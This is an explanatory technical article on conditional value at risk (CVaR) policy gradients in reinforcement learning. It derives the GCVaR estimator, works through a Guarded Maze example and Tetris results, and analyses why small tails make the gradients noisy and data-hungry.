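# Why CVaR policy gradients waste data and miss good strategies, and how to fix them

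## Learning from the worst episodes: the basic ideas

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average outcome over the worst few per cent of cases. It comes from finance, where it describes how much a portfolio loses when things go badly. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually with the goal of a high average reward. An agent trained to maximise CVaR instead aims for a high average over its worst runs, and may give up some reward on ordinary runs to get it. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, name driving, robotic surgery and finance as fields where this trade-off makes sense.

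The most popular way to train such agents is the policy gradient, which runs the agent many times and then makes the actions from its better runs more likely. The CVaR version learns only from the worst runs. If the goal is to improve the worst 5% of runs, it discards the other 95%, including nearly all the runs that went well.

### Episodes, returns and the policy gradient

An episode is one complete run of a task. At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The return R is the total reward of the episode. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the worked example below does not. The return is random because the environment contains chance events and the agent picks actions at random.

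The policy π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, where θ denotes the adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The softmax policy is a common choice. It computes a number for each action, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the probabilities add up to one.

Training means changing θ so that the expected return E[R] rises, and for that the learner needs the gradient of E[R] with respect to θ. Write τ for an episode, with its whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its probability is a product:

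P_θ(τ) = P(s_0) × ∏_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) × P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The learner usually does not know the environment's part of this product. The way round the problem is the identity ∇P = P × ∇log P, which turns the gradient of an expectation back into an expectation:

∇E[R] = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R × S]

Here S = ∇log P_θ(τ) is the score of the episode. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

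S = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

which the learner can compute from its own policy. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, rely on the same cancellation for CVaR.

In practice the learner runs a batch of N episodes, multiplies each return by the score, and averages:

∇E[R] ≈ (1/N) Σ_i R_i S_i

It then moves θ a small step in that direction. The score of an episode is the direction in parameter space that makes its actions more probable, and the return scales the push in that direction. The probabilities of all episodes always sum to one, so the gradient of that sum, which equals the expected score, is zero. Subtracting a constant from every return therefore does not change the expected gradient. Tamar and colleagues subtract the batch's average return in their ordinary policy gradient to make the estimate less noisy. With that subtraction, above-average episodes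 become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

### Quantiles and CVaR

Let α be the risk level, the fraction of worst episodes that counts. Greenberg and colleagues give 1% to 5% as the common range. The α-quantile q is the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of episodes have returns at or below it. In finance its name is value at risk. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α. If returns have a continuous distribution, this is a conditional mean:

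CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q]

If some returns occur with positive probability, as they do in games with fixed point values, the conditional mean can include too many episodes. The definition that always works averages the quantiles themselves:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

where q_u is the u-quantile. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use this form, and note that CVaR becomes the ordinary mean as α approaches 1. The ordinary policy gradient is thus the special case α = 1.

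Maximising the quantile q would ignore how bad the returns below it are. If every return in the worst 5% became ten times worse, the 5% quantile could stay the same. Unlike CVaR, value at risk (the finance term for this quantile) can also rate two portfolios together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks, which would penalise diversification, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

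The same work contains a second formula for CVaR, on which several later training methods depend. Rockafellar and Uryasev write it for losses, as a minimum, with a confidence level of 95% where α here is 5%. For returns it becomes a maximum:

CVaR = max over y of { y − E[max(y − R, 0)] / α }

The maximum is at y = q, the quantile. Raising y by a tiny amount ε adds ε through the first term and subtracts ε × P(R < y)/α through the second, because only episodes with returns below y affect the second term. The total therefore increases as long as less than a fraction α of episodes has returns below y, and it stops increasing at q. An episode's shortfall, max(q − R, 0), is the amount by which its return falls below q, or zero if it doesn't. CVaR is q minus the average shortfall among the worst fraction α of episodes.

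This formula is attractive because, for a fixed y, it contains nothing more complicated than an ordinary expectation. The learner could hold y fixed and improve the policy with any method made for averages, using −max(y − R, 0) as the reward at the end of the episode. For this reason, Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe CVaR optimisation as a two-level problem, where the outer level chooses y and the inner level is ordinary policy learning.

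### Risk over the whole episode

All of this concerns static CVaR, which is calculated from the return of the complete episode. Dynamic CVaR applies the risk measure afresh at every time step. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, prefer static CVaR because a person choosing a risk level can tell what it means. A level of 5%, for example, refers to the worst one in twenty runs. Dynamic CVaR is easier to optimise step by step, but its values are hard to interpret and it can make behaviour too cautious or too bold.

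Luo and Delage note that static CVaR does not break down into a CVaR problem for each step, so the standard recursive methods of reinforcement learning do not apply directly. The best action may also depend on the past. An agent that has already collected plenty of reward can take a gamble that, from the same state, would put an episode with less reward so far into the worst 5%. The exact fix is to add the running total of rewards to the state. Many implementations skip this step. Tamar and colleagues, for example, trained a Tetris policy that used only the current state and still obtained sensible risk-averse play.

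A designer can maximise CVaR itself, or maximise the average return while keeping CVaR above some floor. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) presents the second option alongside plain maximisation of the mean. Both uses of CVaR require its gradient with respect to θ.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small test problem in which the average and the CVaR recommend different routes. The Guarded Maze is a square of 8 by 8 units with walls. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves left, right, up or down, one unit at a time, with a little random noise added to each move. Its rewards follow these rules:

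- Reaching the goal earns 16 points.
- Each step costs 1 point, up to 32 deductions. The episode may run for 160 steps, but the later ones are free.
- The shortest route crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is present and takes a payment, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 32.

The agent sees only its own position, so it cannot find out in advance whether the guard is there or how much the guard will take.

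To calculate by hand, we remove the noise and fix the starting point. We assume the short path through the guarded zone takes 6 steps and the safe path around it takes 14. These lengths are illustrative, but they keep the important feature of the original, which is that the detour lowers the return by more than the guard does on average.

On the short path, the return without a guard is 16 − 6 = 10. The expected payment is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, so the mean return is 10 − 6.4 = 3.6.

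For the 5% CVaR, start with the chance that the payment exceeds some amount c. The guard must be present and the exponential draw must be larger than c, so the chance is 0.2 × e^(−c/32). Setting this to 0.05 gives e^(−c/32) = 1/4, or c = 32 ln 4 ≈ 44.4. The 5% quantile of the return is therefore 10 − 44.4 = −34.4. An exponential distribution has no memory: among payments above any threshold, the average excess over the threshold is again 32. The average payment in the worst 5% of episodes is then 44.4 + 32 = 76.4, and

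CVaR = 10 − (32 ln 4 + 32) ≈ −66.4

The maximum formula gives the same answer. At y = −34.4 the average shortfall within the tail is 32, and −34.4 − 32 = −66.4. Other values of y give lower results, such as −70.1 at y = −20 and −69.6 at y = −50.

**The long path.** The return is always 16 − 14 = 2. Mean and CVaR are both 2.

An agent that wanders without reaching the guard or the goal receives all 32 deductions and nothing else, so its mean return and CVaR are both −32.

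| Strategy | Mean return | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 3.6 | −34.4 | −66.4 |
| Long path | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staying away | −32 | −32 | −32 |

The short path has the best mean, and the long path has the best CVaR. Staying away, the last entry, is useless by ordinary standards, yet its CVaR is twice as good as the short path's. An agent that has learned to avoid the guard but hasn't learned the long path therefore improves its CVaR by staying away.

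The long path is better than the short path at every risk level α below 80%, not only at 5%. For α above 20%, the tail includes all the episodes with a guard plus some without, so the CVaR of the short path is 10 − 6.4/α, which reaches the long path's 2 at α = 80%. Staying away beats the short path only when α is below about 15%. The maze also shows why the definition by quantiles is necessary. At α = 50%, the quantile of the short path is 10 and every return is at or below 10, so the conditional mean E[R | R ≤ q] is the plain average, 3.6. The true average over the worst half is 10 − 12.8 = −2.8.

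Other researchers have changed the maze, so figures from one paper do not always apply to another. In Luo and colleagues' version, the goal is worth 10 points and the guard's zone adds a random amount that averages zero.

### One decision, two gradients

A single fork in the maze is enough to watch the two goals pull apart. Suppose that the policy has one parameter θ and chooses only between the two paths, taking the short one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score of a short-path episode is then 1 − p, and that of a long-path episode is −p. The expected policy gradient for the mean is

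p × 3.6 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 2 × (−p) = 1.6 × p(1 − p)

This gradient is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so ordinary training always drifts towards the short path. At p = 1/2 the gradient is 0.4.

Under the same mixed policy with p = 1/2, a guard charges the agent in 10% of all episodes. The worst 5% of episodes are the half of these with the larger payments, above 32 ln 2 ≈ 22.2, so the 5% CVaR is 10 − 22.2 − 32 = −44.2. This is well below −32.2, the midpoint between the CVaRs of the two pure strategies, because the worst 5% includes none of the long-path episodes, which each return 2 points. For any p above about one third, the same reasoning gives CVaR = −22 − 32 ln(4p), whose derivative with respect to θ is −32(1 − p). At p = 1/2 this derivative is −16, while the derivative of the mean is +0.4.

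So the CVaR gradient is strong and points in the right direction. But every episode in the worst 5% took the short path and met the guard. Half of the batch took the long path and returned 2 each time, and none of those episodes is in the tail. The policy moves towards the long path only because it is the only alternative to the short path in this simplified fork.

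## How the CVaR gradient is derived and why most episodes drop out

In the simplified fork, the CVaR is a known function of p, so we could differentiate it directly. This isn't possible with a neural network and an unknown environment, so the learner needs a formula it can estimate from episodes, like the one for the mean. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived such a formula in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*, an early version of their 2015 paper. It resembles an ordinary policy gradient restricted to the worst episodes, except that the learner must subtract the quantile q from every return.

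### Differentiating an average whose edge moves

Assume that the return is bounded between −b and b and has a density f_θ(r). CVaR is then an integral up to the quantile:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫_{−b}^{q} r f_θ(r) dr

The parameters θ enter this expression twice. They shape the density, and they also determine q, the upper limit. The Leibniz rule, which covers integrals with moving limits, gives one term for each effect:

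∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫_{−b}^{q} r ∇f_θ(r) dr + q f_θ(q) ∇q ]

The second term is awkward, because it contains the density at the quantile and the gradient of the quantile, and the learner knows neither. But the tail always has probability α, whatever θ is:

∫_{−b}^{q} f_θ(r) dr = α

Since the right-hand side is constant, differentiating both sides gives

∫_{−b}^{q} ∇f_θ(r) dr + f_θ(q) ∇q = 0

So f_θ(q) ∇q equals −∫ ∇f_θ(r) dr. Putting this into the second term removes both unknowns:

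∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫_{−b}^{q} (r − q) ∇f_θ(r) dr

The identity ∇f = f × ∇log f then turns the integral into an average over the tail:

∇CVaR = E[ ∇log f_θ(R) × (R − q) | R ≤ q ]

One obstacle remains. The density of the return depends on the whole environment, so the learner cannot compute its logarithm. It can compute the score S of each episode, and this is enough. The density at r collects the probabilities of all episodes with return r, so ∇log f_θ(r) is the average score of those episodes. Replacing one by the other leaves the expectation unchanged:

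∇CVaR = E[ S × (R − q) | R ≤ q ]

Tamar and colleagues derive this last line differently, using a multidimensional version of the Leibniz rule. They have to assume that the set of tail episodes consists of finitely many connected pieces.

We can check the formula on the fork in the maze. At p = 1/2, every tail episode took the short path and has a score of 1/2, and tail returns average 32 points below q. The formula gives 1/2 × (−32) = −16, which matches direct differentiation.

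### Why the subtracted number has to be q

Suppose a small change in the policy adds a little probability to an episode in the tail with return r. The tail must hold exactly α, so the same amount of probability leaves at its top edge, where returns equal q. The tail's average return therefore changes in proportion to r − q.

The same argument explains why the good episodes drop out. If the policy shifts probability between episodes with returns above q, the worst fraction α is unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The formula therefore correctly omits these returns, even if a learner could have gained from them.

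In an ordinary policy gradient the subtracted constant does not matter, because the expected score over all episodes is zero. Over the tail alone it usually isn't. The derivation above shows that

E[S | R ≤ q] = −f_θ(q) ∇q / α

which vanishes only if the quantile stays still when θ changes. If the learner subtracts some other number c, the expected result is

E[ S × (R − c) | R ≤ q ] = ∇CVaR + (q − c) × E[S | R ≤ q]

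and no amount of data removes the second term. The average return of the tail looks like a natural choice for c, since ordinary policy gradients often subtract an average. In the fork at p = 1/2 it would be disastrous. All tail episodes have the same score there, so the deviations from their average cancel and the gradient comes out as zero instead of −16.

Running an ordinary policy gradient on only the worst episodes of a batch is equivalent to subtracting nothing, or setting c = 0. The supplement to the 2015 version contains a counterexample. Let the return follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let α = 0.5. The quantile is then θ, and the CVaR is θ − √(2/π), or about θ − 0.8. Raising θ by one raises the CVaR by one, so the true gradient is 1 everywhere.

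The score here is R − θ, and its average over the lower half of the distribution is −√(2/π). The naive estimator therefore has the expected value

E[ S × R | R ≤ q ] = 1 − √(2/π) θ ≈ 1 − 0.8 θ

At θ = 10 this is about −7, which has the wrong sign and is seven times too large in magnitude. The sign is wrong whenever θ exceeds √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. (The supplement has a sign error and puts the reversal at θ below −1.25.) A learner following the naive gradient would settle at θ ≈ 1.25 from any starting point, although the CVaR keeps improving as θ grows. Larger batches would only make it settle there more precisely, so the estimator is inconsistent.

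### A shorter derivation

The maximum formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev leads to the same gradient in a few lines. Write G for the quantity that it maximises over y:

G(y, θ) = y − E[max(y − R, 0)] / α

A change in θ affects G directly, through the distribution of returns, and indirectly, because the best y moves. But at the best y, which is q, the slope of G in the y direction is zero, so the indirect effect vanishes to first order. This is the envelope theorem. The learner may differentiate as if q were a fixed number:

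∇CVaR = −(1/α) ∇E[max(q − R, 0)] = −(1/α) E[ S × max(q − R, 0) ]

The shortfall of a tail episode is q − R, so this is the same as the earlier formula. The subtraction of q, which looked like a correction there, is part of the definition of the shortfall.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this argument to an agent's costs, where the upper tail is the bad one and the signs are reversed. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extends it to coherent risk measures, a family that includes CVaR and is defined by a few axioms. The proof combines the envelope theorem with the score identity, and the resulting formula includes earlier gradient formulas as special cases.

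### When the parameters change the outcomes instead of their probabilities

An older formula for the CVaR gradient contains neither a score nor a subtracted quantile. Hong and Liu (2009), in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk*, proved that the gradient is a conditional expectation, in a setting where θ affects only the value of each random outcome and leaves its probability alone. Written for returns, their result is

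∇CVaR = E[ ∇R | R ≤ q ]

Suppose an investor puts a share θ of their money in stock A and the rest in stock B. The investor is too small to move the market, so the chance of a crash is the same for every θ, but how much the investor loses in one depends on θ. The return is R = θ R_A + (1 − θ) R_B, and its derivative with respect to θ is R_A − R_B. The CVaR gradient is the average of this difference over the investor's worst days. If A does worse than B on average on those days, the investor should hold less of A.

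The envelope argument explains why the formulas differ. With q held fixed, θ can change the expected shortfall by changing the outcomes or their probabilities. In the portfolio θ changes only the outcomes, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes only the probabilities. An episode with a given sequence of states, actions and rewards has the same return under every policy, so ∇R is zero. This is why Tamar and colleagues could not use the older formula and had to derive their own.

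It can still be useful for agents when the risk comes from uncertainty about which model of the environment is correct, as in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025). The method draws several candidate models and computes the policy's overall cost under each. That cost is a smooth function of the policy, so the method can compute its gradient under each model and average the gradients over the models where the cost is highest.

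Where both formulas apply, Hong and Liu's older one can be far more precise than the score formula. In the normal example, the return is θ plus noise that does not depend on θ. Its derivative with respect to θ is 1 in every sample, so Hong and Liu's formula gives the exact answer from a single tail outcome. The score formula gives noisy estimates that must be averaged over many samples to get close to 1.

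### GCVaR on a batch of twenty episodes

Tamar and colleagues call their sampling algorithm GCVaR. One update works as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy, and record the return R_i and the score S_i of each.
2. Sort the returns and take the one in position αN, rounded up, counting from the worst. This is the empirical quantile q̂.
3. Give each episode with R_i ≤ q̂ the weight (R_i − q̂)/(αN), and every other episode the weight zero.
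4. Multiply each score by its weight, add up the results, and move θ a small step in that direction.

Take a half-trained agent in the maze whose paths vary in length. Suppose that 20 episodes produce these returns, already sorted:

−71, −38, −19, −7, −4, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10

With α = 0.2, the tail has αN = 4 episodes, and q̂ = −7. The table compares the GCVaR weights with those of the ordinary policy gradient, which subtracts the batch average of −3.2 and divides by 20.

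| Return | GCVaR weight | Ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|
| −71 | −16 | −3.39 |
| −38 | −7.75 | −1.74 |
| −19 | −3 | −0.79 |
| −7 | 0 | −0.19 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.26 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.66 |

Only three of the 20 episodes influence the update. Sixteen drop out because their returns lie above the quantile. The episode with return −7 is in the tail, but it defines the quantile, so its weight is zero. Losing that episode matters in a small batch. With α = 5% and the same 20 episodes, the tail would consist of the single worst episode, q̂ would be −71, and all 20 weights would be zero. At the same α, a batch of 100 would have five episodes in the tail, four of them with nonzero weight.

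The weights are also consistent with the CVaR of the batch, which is the mean of the four worst returns. They add up to −26.75, and −7 − 26.75 = −33.75, which equals that mean.

GCVaR never gives an episode a positive weight. The ordinary policy gradient makes 15 of these episodes more likely and five less likely, whereas GCVaR can only make the three worst less likely. Other behaviour becomes more likely because probabilities must add up to one, but the update contains no information about which alternatives are good. Later methods add a baseline across the whole batch, which gives the other episodes some weight again.

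The naive version weights each of the four worst episodes by R_i/(αN). On this batch, the weights are −17.75, −9.5, −4.75 and −1.75. If the designer adds 100 points to every return, the task doesn't change. The GCVaR weights also stay the same, because q̂ rises by 100 too. But the naive weights become +7.25, +15.5, +20.25 and +23.25, so the learner starts to reinforce its four worst episodes.

### Bias and convergence

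GCVaR estimates the quantile and the gradient from the same batch. The empirical quantile is a biased estimate of q, so the gradient estimate is also biased. Tamar and colleagues show that the gradient estimate is still consistent, meaning that it converges to the true CVaR gradient with probability one as N grows.

The proof splits the estimate into three parts. The first is what GCVaR would compute using the exact q, and it is unbiased. The second comes from the few episodes that q̂ puts on the wrong side of the tail's boundary. Their returns are close to q, so their weights are small. The third is the quantile error, q − q̂, multiplied by the sum of the scores in the tail and divided by αN.

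The error in the empirical quantile determines how fast the bias of GCVaR shrinks. This error is typically proportional to 1/√N, and the supplement uses this to prove that the bias is O(N^−1/2). Quadrupling the batch size N therefore halves the bound. The actual bias may be smaller, because the proof uses the absolute size of the error and ignores any cancellation between overestimates and underestimates. Hong and Liu's estimator has a smaller bias, which shrinks faster than 1/√N, because it uses the quantile only to decide which outcomes belong to the tail, not to compute their weights.

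In the fork at p = 1/2, with α = 5% and 1,000 episodes, these errors typically shift the gradient estimate by about 2.2, against a true value of −16. The fraction of the batch below the true quantile q has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The density of returns at q is 0.05/32 per point, so q̂ is typically off by about 4.4 points. Every tail score is 1/2, so the gradient estimate shifts by half that amount. Most of this error averages out over many batches, leaving the bias.

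The estimated CVaR is much less sensitive to the same error in the quantile. Tangri and Calliess note that the effect is only second order, because the maximum formula is flat at its top. On the short path, moving y from −34.4 to −20 lowered the result by less than 4 points. But the error enters the gradient in direct proportion, multiplied by the average tail score. A learner can therefore estimate its CVaR fairly well but its gradient much less accurately.

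The 2014 version only conjectured the rate of the bias and left convergence to future work. The 2015 version proves the rate and shows that, under suitable conditions, θ converges to a local optimum of the CVaR, meaning a policy that no small change improves. The bias makes convergence harder to prove than for ordinary policy gradients, whose errors cancel over many updates. If the step size falls as 1/t, where t counts the updates, a fixed batch size could leave a persistent error. Increasing the batch size very slowly, for example in proportion to (log t)⁴, is enough to avoid this, because the sum of the bias times the step size over all updates is then finite.

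These results assume returns are continuous. In the supplement, states and actions can be discrete as long as rewards are continuous, which suits tasks with separate routes and random payments. The maze doesn't fully meet this assumption, since some of its returns are exactly 10 or 2. But the derivation needs a smooth density only near q, and it still applies at p = 1/2 because the 5% quantile falls among the guard's payments. If many episodes tie at q, they all receive weight zero, and training can stall.

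### Tetris

Tamar and colleagues tested GCVaR on Tetris, which has far too many board positions for methods that handle each state separately. They used the standard 10-by-20 board and the usual seven shapes. To make risk matter, they awarded 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once, and capped each game at 1,000 steps.

Clearing four lines together earns 16 points, compared with 4 points for clearing them one by one. If each step places one piece of four squares, a full game can clear at most 400 lines, worth 400 points as singles and 1,600 in groups of four. But a player who waits for large groups has to let the stack grow and may lose before the right piece arrives.

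The policy was a softmax over hand-designed features of the board. Training began with several rounds of ordinary policy gradient, to give both methods the same reasonable starting point. One copy then continued with the ordinary gradient and the other switched to GCVaR with α = 5% and N = 1,000, until both had roughly converged. Each GCVaR update thus had a tail of 50 games.

The GCVaR policy ended with a higher CVaR and a lower average return than the ordinary policy. It also had fewer very low scores in 10,000 test games with each final policy. The learned weights suggest how it did this. They differed most for wells, which are columns of empty squares with filled squares on both sides, and the GCVaR policy avoided moves that create deep ones. Filling a deep well can clear several lines at once, but leaving it open makes the stack higher.

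The Tetris experiment is good evidence that the gradient works on a large problem and produces the expected cautious play, even though Tetris scores are whole numbers and so violate the continuity assumption. It is weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because the agent had already learned to play through the ordinary policy gradient. The experiment was not meant to achieve record scores. The best Tetris players at the time came from a different family of methods, which nobody had adapted to CVaR.

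A second experiment used α = 1% and only 200 games per update, so the tail contained two games. The better of the two defined the quantile, so only the worse one determined the direction of each step. The experiment compared plain GCVaR with a version that altered the game's random transitions to make bad positions more common and corrected the weights for the change. The altered version converged significantly faster because its gradient estimates were less noisy.

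## How much noise comes from using so few episodes

The Tetris run with two games in its tail was an extreme case, but small tails are normal. GCVaR uses only the worst αN episodes in a batch of N, so a batch of 400 leaves 20 at α = 5% and 4 at α = 1%. According to Greenberg and colleagues, this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with an ordinary policy gradient. They also adapt a general convergence theorem to bound the squared gradient that remains after training by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more updates, but the second, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by αN, does not.

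### The error in the average shortfall

Assume for now that the learner knows q exactly. It can estimate the average shortfall in the tail by adding up the shortfalls in the batch and dividing by αN:

m̂ = (1/(αN)) Σ_i X_i, with X_i = max(q − R_i, 0)

Each X_i is zero with probability 1 − α. Suppose that the others follow an exponential distribution with mean m, as they do on the maze's short path. The mean square of an exponential variable is 2m², so over all episodes E[X] = αm and E[X²] = 2αm². The variance of X is therefore 2αm² − α²m², and

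Var(m̂) = N × Var(X) / (αN)² = m² (2/α − 1)/N

The relative error is the square root of this variance divided by m:

relative error = √((2/α − 1)/N)

With 400 episodes, the error is about 31% at α = 5% and about 70% at α = 1%, compared with 5% at α = 100%, where every episode counts. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to 10% takes 3,900 episodes at α = 5% and 19,900 at α = 1%.

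Heavier tails increase the relative variance. Tangri and Calliess give its general form as K/(αN) − 1/N, where K is the mean square of the nonzero shortfalls divided by the square of their mean. K is 2 for an exponential distribution, 4 if the probability of a loss above x falls as 1/x³, and 6 if it falls as 1/x^2.5. If it falls as 1/x², the variance is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

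| α | Tail episodes out of 400 | Error, exponential tail | Episodes for 10% error | Error, 1/x³ tail | Episodes for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 21.8% | 1,900 | 31.2% | 3,900 |
| 5% | 20 | 31.2% | 3,900 | 44.4% | 7,900 |
| 1% | 4 | 70.5% | 19,900 | 99.9% | 39,900 |

K is at least 1, and it equals 1 when all nonzero shortfalls are the same size. Even then, 400 episodes give an error of 22% at α = 5% and 50% at α = 1%, because the number of tail episodes varies from batch to batch.

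### Quantile error

In the exponential case, about half of the variance comes from how many episodes fall below q, and half from the sizes of their shortfalls. At α = 5%, a batch has an average of 20 episodes below q, with a standard deviation of 4.4. At α = 1%, the average is 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and nearly 2% of batches have no episodes below q.

In practice the learner doesn't know q. GCVaR always takes the same number of episodes and lets the estimated quantile q̂ vary instead. Because the maximum formula is flat at its top, an error in q̂ changes the estimated CVaR by only about

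f(q) × (q̂ − q)² / (2α)

where f(q) is the density of returns at q. On the short path, with α = 5% and 400 episodes, q̂ is typically off by 7 points, which changes the CVaR by about 0.8 points. The luck of which episodes land in the batch typically shifts the estimate by 10 points. This argument needs a smooth density at q. If many returns tie there, the formula has a corner at its top, and a small error in the quantile costs an amount proportional to the error.

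The gradient isn't protected in this way, but quantile error doesn't always make it noisier. In the fork at p = 1/2, with 400 episodes and α = 5%, the true gradient is −16. The estimate would typically be off by 5.0 if the learner knew q, but it is off by only about 3.5 when the learner uses q̂. A batch with too many bad episodes also has a lower q̂, which shrinks each episode's weight, so the two errors partly cancel. The cancellation is this large because all tail episodes in the fork have the same score. If the average tail score were zero, an error in q̂ would have no first-order effect on the gradient.

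### One return for many actions

The fork has one decision per episode, but real episodes may contain hundreds, and GCVaR multiplies the score of every decision in an episode by the same shortfall. An action that had nothing to do with the bad outcome therefore gets as much blame as the action that caused it. The undeserved blame averages out over many episodes, but 20 are too few.

To see the size of the effect, add nine irrelevant decisions to the fork, each a fair choice between two equivalent moves with its own parameter. Each has a score of 1/2 or −1/2, so it adds as much to the mean squared length of an episode's contribution as the fork itself does, and nothing to the true gradient. With T decisions in total and q known, the relative error becomes

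√((2T/α − 1)/N)

For T = 10, α = 5% and N = 400, this is 100%. The noise is as large as the gradient.

Ordinary policy gradients have this problem too, though without the factor 1/α. Multiplying each action's score only by the rewards that came after it is a simple partial fix for them. It doesn't carry over directly to CVaR, because an episode's shortfall depends on its total return, including rewards from before the action. A critic is another way to work out which actions mattered.

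### What theory says about the dependence on α

No learning algorithm can avoid the factor 1/α in the worst case. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved this for static CVaR in problems with S states and A actions, in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*. For any algorithm, the gap between the best possible CVaR and the current policy's CVaR, summed over K episodes, is at least proportional to √(SAK/α) on some problems. Bringing the average gap down to ε therefore takes at least on the order of SA/(αε²) episodes.

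Guarantees for actual algorithms are often worse. The method in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/α². *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) covers a broad class of static risk measures, with a bound that grows with the square of the steepest slope in the risk formula. For CVaR that slope is 1/α, so the bound also grows as 1/α². Wang and colleagues have an algorithm that reaches 1/α, but only under a continuity assumption.

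For dynamic CVaR, the number of samples needed can grow as 1/α². Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) proved a lower bound proportional to 1/α in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) proved another in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, which is proportional to 1/α² but grows more slowly with the length of the task. Ignoring constants, the second bound is larger when α is below about (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, that threshold is about 1%.

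Most of these results are for problems with few enough states to handle each one separately, and several assume a simulator that can sample from any state. They are not about policy gradients. Ni and Lai (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, analyse a policy gradient for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy but give no rate. The closest explicit rate for a gradient method comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that, for convex problems, the computation needed is proportional to 1/(αε²), up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the simple αN calculation.

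### When CVaR is a constraint

Suppose the designer wants the highest mean return for which CVaR stays above a floor b. A common method is to maximise

E[R] + λ (CVaR − b)

where the multiplier λ sets how much the constraint counts. After each batch, the learner raises λ if the estimated CVaR is below b and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimate is above b. Tail noise now enters twice, through the estimated CVaR that moves λ and through the CVaR gradient that λ multiplies.

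If a policy has shortfalls like those on the short path and a true CVaR 5 points above the floor, then with 400 episodes and α = 5%, its estimated CVaR falls below the floor in roughly 30% of batches. In those batches, the learner raises λ when it should lower it. At α = 1%, this happens in roughly 35% of batches. Some of these mistakes cancel over many updates, but in the meantime the policy drifts between too much caution and too much risk. A larger λ doesn't make the direction of the CVaR gradient more accurate, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

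Convergence proofs reflect the difficulty. The proof in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), like the one for GCVaR, requires batches to grow so that the bias in both estimates disappears. *A Stochastic Primal-Dual Method for Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk Constraints* (2019) treats problems outside reinforcement learning, and the number of iterations its method needs grows as 1/(α²ε²).

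The constraint value is sometimes easier to estimate than its gradient. Tangri and Calliess point out that if losses have an upper limit, the shortfalls shrink towards zero as α does, so there is less to estimate. The gradient's relative error still grows as α shrinks.

### A bound built from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid relying on the tail. Their method, Canary, aims to keep a cost C, which is separate from the reward, from exceeding a limit ℓ in more than a fraction α of episodes. With α = 2% and 400 episodes, a learner that counts violations has 8 informative episodes if the policy violates the limit at exactly the permitted rate, and fewer if the policy is safer. A CVaR constraint also has 8. Canary instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, which draw on every episode with a nonzero cost, and that can be all 400.

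Cantelli's inequality turns these two numbers into a bound on the tail. For any distribution with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α and rearranging gives

μ + σ √(1/α − 1) ≤ ℓ

At α = 2%, the limit must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost. The left-hand side is also the highest CVaR possible with this mean and variance, so a policy that meets the condition satisfies the CVaR constraint too.

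For returns, the same bound means that CVaR is at least the mean minus √(1/α − 1) standard deviations. The short path's return has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 19.2, so the bound at α = 5% is −80.1, while the true CVaR is −66.4. The bound is exact on the long path, where the return never varies.

In the maze, the bound is no easier to estimate than CVaR. With 400 episodes at α = 5%, its typical error on the short path is about 12 points, against 10 for CVaR, because squaring gives the largest payments even more influence. Canary's theoretical advantage is that, as α approaches zero, the relative error of the Cantelli constraint stays bounded if costs are common and not too heavy-tailed, whereas the relative error of the CVaR gradient grows without limit.

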